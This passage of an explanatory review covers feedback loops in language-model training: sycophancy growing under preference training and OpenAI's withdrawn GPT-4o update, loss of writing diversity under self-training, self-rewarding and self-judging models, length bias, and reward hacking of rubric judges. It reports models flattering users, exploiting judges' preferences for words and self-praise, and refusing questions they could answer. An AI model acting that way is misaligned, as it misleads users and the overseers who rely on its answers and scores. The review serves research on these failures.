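The disagreement is over whether preference training is the main cause of sycophancy, and therefore where developers should intervene. Shapira and colleagues say sycophancy often grows during preference training, but it did not grow consistently across the nine comparisons. In OLMo 3, preventing every increase after SFT would have kept the SycEval score at 60.5% instead of 67.9%, which would be a real improvement but would leave most of the sycophancy in place.

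The papers also use different kinds of preference data. Shapira and colleagues chose reward models trained on human judgements. Much of the preference data in the other paper appears to come from models. One part of OLMo 3's data is labelled "llm_judged", and one of SmolLM3's two datasets pairs answers from a large and a small Qwen model. The nine comparisons are therefore a weak test of what happens when a developer trains on users' own ratings.

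Preference training could also be the original source of sycophancy that appears during SFT. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models that had already gone through preference training wrote a sizable portion of the SFT data. If users' ratings made one company's chatbot more agreeable, another company's model could pick up that tendency through SFT on the chatbot's answers. Researchers comparing training stages would then attribute the sycophancy to SFT, even though ratings had produced it in the earlier model. To test this, they could run SFT separately on human-written and model-written answers to the same prompts and compare the results.

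### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users complained of flattery, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days of its release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

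This is good evidence that user approval can be a risky training signal, but it does not isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update also changed how the model handled memory and recent data. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

OpenAI's pre-release tests missed the problem for related reasons. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that offline evaluations did not catch the sycophancy and that testers had no explicit instructions to look for it. Some testers said the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because a trial with a small number of users gave favourable results. OpenAI explains that such trials measure thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do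 well on these measures, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback, give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, and let users personalise ChatGPT's behaviour more. Long-term satisfaction is a better signal if people come to regret following flattering advice. It would help less if they become dependent on the flattery, an effect reported in research that Yang and colleagues cite. Personalisation could increase sycophancy if users choose a more agreeable model.

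### One round and many

All of this evidence concerns a single round of training, so it does not show that sycophancy keeps growing as each model learns from ratings of the previous model's answers. The formula starts from a fixed model, the checkpoints are stages in the training of one model, and OpenAI withdrew its update before the new answers could shape later versions.

The formula suggests how agreement could grow. If each round starts from the previous model, and agreeing answers keep a reward advantage of 0.5 with η at 1, agreement rises from 20% to 29% in the first round, 40% in the second, 75% by the fifth and 97% by the tenth. If each round instead starts from the initial model, with the same reward and strength of optimisation, agreement stays at 29%. The same difference between continued training and fresh starts appeared in the DPO experiments on other traits.

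A real loop might slow down if users notice extreme flattery and rate it lower, as the complaints about GPT-4o suggest they may. But it might speed up if people who dislike flattery leave and those who enjoy it stay, because the average rating would then favour agreement more each time. The experiments on implanted sycophancy don't show which effect is stronger, because no users rated the answers.

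As with demographic bias, comparing successive commercial models would not be enough to identify a loop, because research cited by Shapira and colleagues found that sycophancy also tended to rise with model size. A better experiment would train two chains of models from the same starting point, one on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts and one on ratings from independent judges. If sycophancy kept growing only in the first chain, users' approval of answers to their own questions would be the likely cause.

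## Writing style and models that judge their own outputs

Style is easier to measure than sycophancy, because a program can count words, sentence structures or characters, while measuring sycophancy requires someone to decide whether the user was right. These counts show clearly how a training loop changes text, including when the model rates its own outputs in place of human raters.

### Six generations of summaries, abstracts and stories

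Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, repeatedly fine-tuned the language model OPT-350M on its own outputs to summarise news, complete scientific abstracts or write stories. Each generation's outputs replaced the previous training data, and each round of fine-tuning started from a fresh copy of the model.

The researchers measured variety in wording, syntax and meaning. One measure of wording was the number of different three-word sequences divided by the total number of three-word sequences. For syntax and meaning, they represented each sentence's grammar or content numerically and averaged the distances between sentences. Each cell shows the scores for human text, the first model and the sixth model, in that order, on scales from 0 to 100.

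| Task | Three-word sequences | Syntax | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 81.1 → 68.5 → 49.2 | 3.17 → 1.65 → 0.82 | 46.6 → 47.2 → 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | 75.0 → 48.3 → 29.5 | 4.52 → 3.80 → 4.10 | 40.4 → 39.4 → 37.1 |
| Stories | 70.6 → 44.2 → 38.6 | 4.84 → 4.23 → 1.96 | 43.7 → 41.4 → 42.5 |

Wording narrowed in every task, while variety of meaning barely changed. Guo and colleagues conclude that diversity falls fastest in creative tasks, but their figures support this only in part. After the first model, the measure of wording diversity fell by 13% for stories, compared with 28% for news and 39% for abstracts. The tasks also used different sampling temperatures, such as 0.3 for news and 0.7 for stories, which may explain part of the difference between them.

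In further story experiments, the researchers discarded the 20% of outputs that a grammar classifier rated lowest. This made the decline much worse, probably because such filters favour ordinary sentences. Fresh human stories, which made up about a fifth of each training set, helped only slightly.

Particular writing habits can spread while variety shrinks. Abstracts in the training data often linked to code or data. In one example, the first model's completion contained no links, the third's contained three, and the fifth's contained five.

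### Shared habits

Later work found similar changes. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (2026) concludes that self-training makes surface markers more common while deep syntax disappears. Models also lose variety in their wording at different speeds. In *Break Step* (2026), which ran self-training loops with models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, StableLM-2-1.6B was among the fastest and SmolLM2-1.7B was the slowest. These runs reused the same random seed for sampling, so the ranking may not hold under ordinary sampling.

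The writing of released models has also become less varied, though this is not evidence of a loop. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared two generations of language models with human news writing. Human writing stayed varied over time, while the newer, instruction-tuned models used a narrower range of words and grammatical constructions. By contrast, *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) cites research in which instruction tuning made vocabulary more varied but syntax and meaning less so.

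The same paper cites a sharp rise in words such as "delve" and "crucial" in medical abstracts after the release of public chatbots. Models may have written some of these abstracts, while others may come from researchers who have picked up the vocabulary. Even a perfect detector would remove only the model-written abstracts from later training data.

Different models also share habits. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests and found that they often gave similar answers, sometimes sharing whole phrases. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers formed two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that the study had no human answers for comparison, and people might also keep comparing time to a river. Research by Wenger and Kenett, described in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026),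 did include people, and found that models' answers on standard creativity tests resembled one another substantially more than people's did.

### A model as its own judge

In *self-rewarding training*, a model writes several answers, scores them, and trains on the resulting preferences. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. In each round, the model wrote four answers to a prompt and scored each one out of 5. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair for DPO, and the next round continued from the updated weights. The model's own scores therefore determined which answer was preferred, whereas in the DPO loops on implanted traits this depended on which answer was newer.

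Over three successive models, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, and the model's own rankings agreed with human rankings on 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%. The average answer grew from 1,092 to 1,552 and then 2,552 characters. GPT-4 judged the answers, so their length may have inflated the win rates, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. Their own blind comparison on 50 prompts also favoured the later models.

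A self-judging loop can narrow a model's output even if the judge has no criterion for style. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a judge whose reward for an answer is the log of the model's own probability for it. With β = 1 and training run to completion, each round squares the probabilities, as in the simulation of political lean. A phrasing that the model uses 60% of the time rises to 69% after one round and 84% after two.

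### Self-preference and real quality

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above text of equal quality from other sources. A strong model's text may deserve a high rating, so comparing scores alone can't show whether the judge is biased.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. If GPT-4 favours its own summaries over Llama's with 70% confidence, and Llama favours its own over GPT-4's with 60%, the figures sum to more than 100%, so quality alone can't explain both. The paper reports sums above 100% for every pair of models.

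The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Models that became better at this also showed stronger self-preference. When the researchers swapped the summaries' author labels, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to the summary labelled as their own on one dataset, but the swap had no clear effect on the other. These results suggest, but do not prove, that recognition contributes to self-preference. Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices when the order of the summaries changed, so its choices are particularly weak evidence.

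Later methods separate bias from quality more directly. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a reference judgement of quality from the score a model gives its own output. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge wrongly prefers its own poor answer with how often it prefers an equally poor answer from a similar model, so that ordinary mistakes on hard questions don't count as self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference on average after controlling for quality, although the judges varied widely.

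Self-preference in this sense can't directly drive Yuan and colleagues' loop, because all four candidates come from the same model and an equal bonus for each would cancel out. Any effect depends on which of its own answers the model favours. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links self-preference to perplexity. If judges favour text they find predictable, a self-rewarding loop could promote a model's most typical answers over its unusual ones.

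### Rising scores without training

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied *self-refinement*, in which a model criticises its answer, revises it, and keeps the revision if it rates it higher than the original. All the experiments used repeated prompting or selection, and none updated a model's weights.

In one study, researchers measured *self-bias* as the model's score for its own output minus a reference score from people or an automatic measure. One test used translations from Yoruba, scored from −25 to 0 (no errors). Over ten revisions, GPT-4's score for its own translations rose from −6.9 to −0.5, while the human score barely changed, from −15.0 to −15.1. The text did become more fluent and easier to understand, according to an automatic measure.

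The growing gap is partly due to the rule for accepting revisions, which keeps a revision only if the model gives it a higher score. Even an unbiased judge would sometimes overrate a revision by chance, and the rule tends to keep those overrated revisions.

Another experiment reproduced the selection step of self-rewarding training, again without training the model. When Llama 2 7B selected the translation it scored highest out of 32, its self-bias was 20.9, compared with 8.8 for a single translation. Some increase is again inevitable because the highest of 32 noisy scores will usually be too high. The result shows how selection can favour overrated answers, but the experiment didn't test how training on those answers affects a model.

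Outside feedback improved the translations in later revisions. However, the feedback model had access to a correct reference translation, which a developer would rarely have for a new question.

### How a taste for length compounds

A slight preference for long answers can add up over several rounds of training. Suppose a judge prefers an answer that is 30% longer in 55% of comparisons, and the model's answers to a given prompt typically vary in length by about 30%. If each new model imitates the judge's favourites among many candidates, answers grow by about 7% per round and double in ten rounds. Length can keep growing until it reaches a technical limit, unlike the share of answers with a given trait, which can't exceed 100%.

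DPO can produce this growth much faster. At β = 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues used, one round of DPO run to completion would match all ten rounds of imitation. They stopped each round early, but answers still got 42% longer in the first round and 64% longer in the second. Ren and colleagues saw similar growth when another model chose the winning answers.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tested a simple length control on Llama 3 8B. The method chooses the shortest answer with a score close to the highest as the winner, and the longest answer with a score close to the lowest as the loser. A parameter, ρ, sets how close the scores must be. If scores range from 3 to 5 and ρ is 0.1, the winner is the shortest answer with a score of at least 4.8.

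The table compares versions of the fourth round of self-rewarding training, all starting from the same third-round model. The adjusted win rate corrects for differences in length.

| Training | Average characters | Win rate | Adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-round model | 1,967 | 34.6% | 34.9% |
| No length control | 2,063 | 36.1% | 34.7% |
| ρ = 0.1 | 2,005 | 35.4% | 35.5% |
| ρ = 0.3 | 1,806 | 32.0% | 35.8% |

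Without the control, the model won more often, but the gain disappeared after correcting for length. Answers grew by only 5% in that round, so the rapid growth in Llama 2 70B does not happen in every self-rewarding loop. The Llama 3 model already wrote answers of about 1,900 characters before the loop began.

### Outside checks and agreement between rounds

A separate judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), an outside reward model chose the preferred answers, and by the third round answers averaged 5,600 characters, almost three times as long as GPT-4's. A length penalty prevented most of this growth. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), two existing penalties helped much less. One reduced the average length from 1,709 to 1,689, and the other reduced it to 1,613.

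A judge that prefers shorter answers can cause the opposite problem. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) used a judge that chose the shorter answer in 68% of pairs, and the model's answers became much too short. They still shrank when the answers in each pair were almost the same length, because the colloquial style the judge favoured was also brief. Adding a weak training term for imitating the preferred answers restored most of the length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can redirect training toward another.

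*CREAM* (2024) compares how successive models rank the same answers, and relies less on the rankings when agreement is low. This can reduce the influence of erratic judgements. But the check can't detect a bias that both models share, such as a bias toward long answers, because it doesn't make their rankings differ.

Training the judge can also strengthen its biases. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the model compared its own judgements and trained on the ones it preferred. When two judgements gave different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% after one round of this training. The average score rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds, which left less room to distinguish good answers from better ones. Even so, the model's adjusted win rate kept improving through the fourth round. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit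 Rewards* (2024), by contrast, the adjusted win rate of a self-judging version of Llama 3 8B fell from 21.8% to 16.9% in its third round.

### What independent judges can correct

An outside judge can correct a taste that only the trained model has, and a panel can average out errors that its members make independently. But judges often make the same errors. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ (here a correlation, not the length-control setting), the panel is worth about

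n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel to check product labels, measured a correlation of 0.36 among 21 judges, making them worth about 2.6 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.8. The panel was still more accurate than any single member.

Using models from different companies helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But the nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) came from seven families and were equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that differences in family, prompt or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

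Averaging judges' scores does not remove a preference that every judge shares, so a developer would do better to look for a judge without that preference. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that one of four judges, Skywork, lacked the others' preference for longer responses. Overall agreement with human ratings might not reveal such a difference, so developers need to measure each preference separately.

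### Style that carries a judgement

Overusing "delve" makes text monotonous but rarely changes what a reader believes. Hedging can change a reader's beliefs, because "this drug may interact with alcohol" expresses less certainty than "this drug interacts with alcohol". Warmth can also change them if it makes a bad plan sound good. A longer answer may change them by adding useful detail, or it may only add padding.

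*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) provides the closest evidence on hedging. When a judge gave low scores to a certain kind of correct answer, the model trained on those scores learned to refuse such questions, even ones it could answer correctly. Using a panel of judges did not fix this. Rewarding agreement among the model's own answers avoided the problem and worked as well as training with an answer key. So a model's own judgement can be safer than an outside judge's, at least for questions with definite answers.

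Training doesn't amplify every preference a judge has. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers gave judges a known preference for certain words, formats, tones or self-praise. Models learned to exploit the preferences for words and self-praise on both datasets, but they exploited the preferences for tone and format on only one dataset each. Self-praise also tells readers that an answer is good, whether or not it is.

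Yuan and colleagues tracked length, but not hedging or warmth. A developer would have to count hedging separately in correct and incorrect answers for the count to be useful. Suppose a model at first hedges in 20% of its correct answers and 60% of its incorrect ones, and after several rounds it hedges in 60% of both. A reader can then no longer use hedging to tell which answers to doubt.
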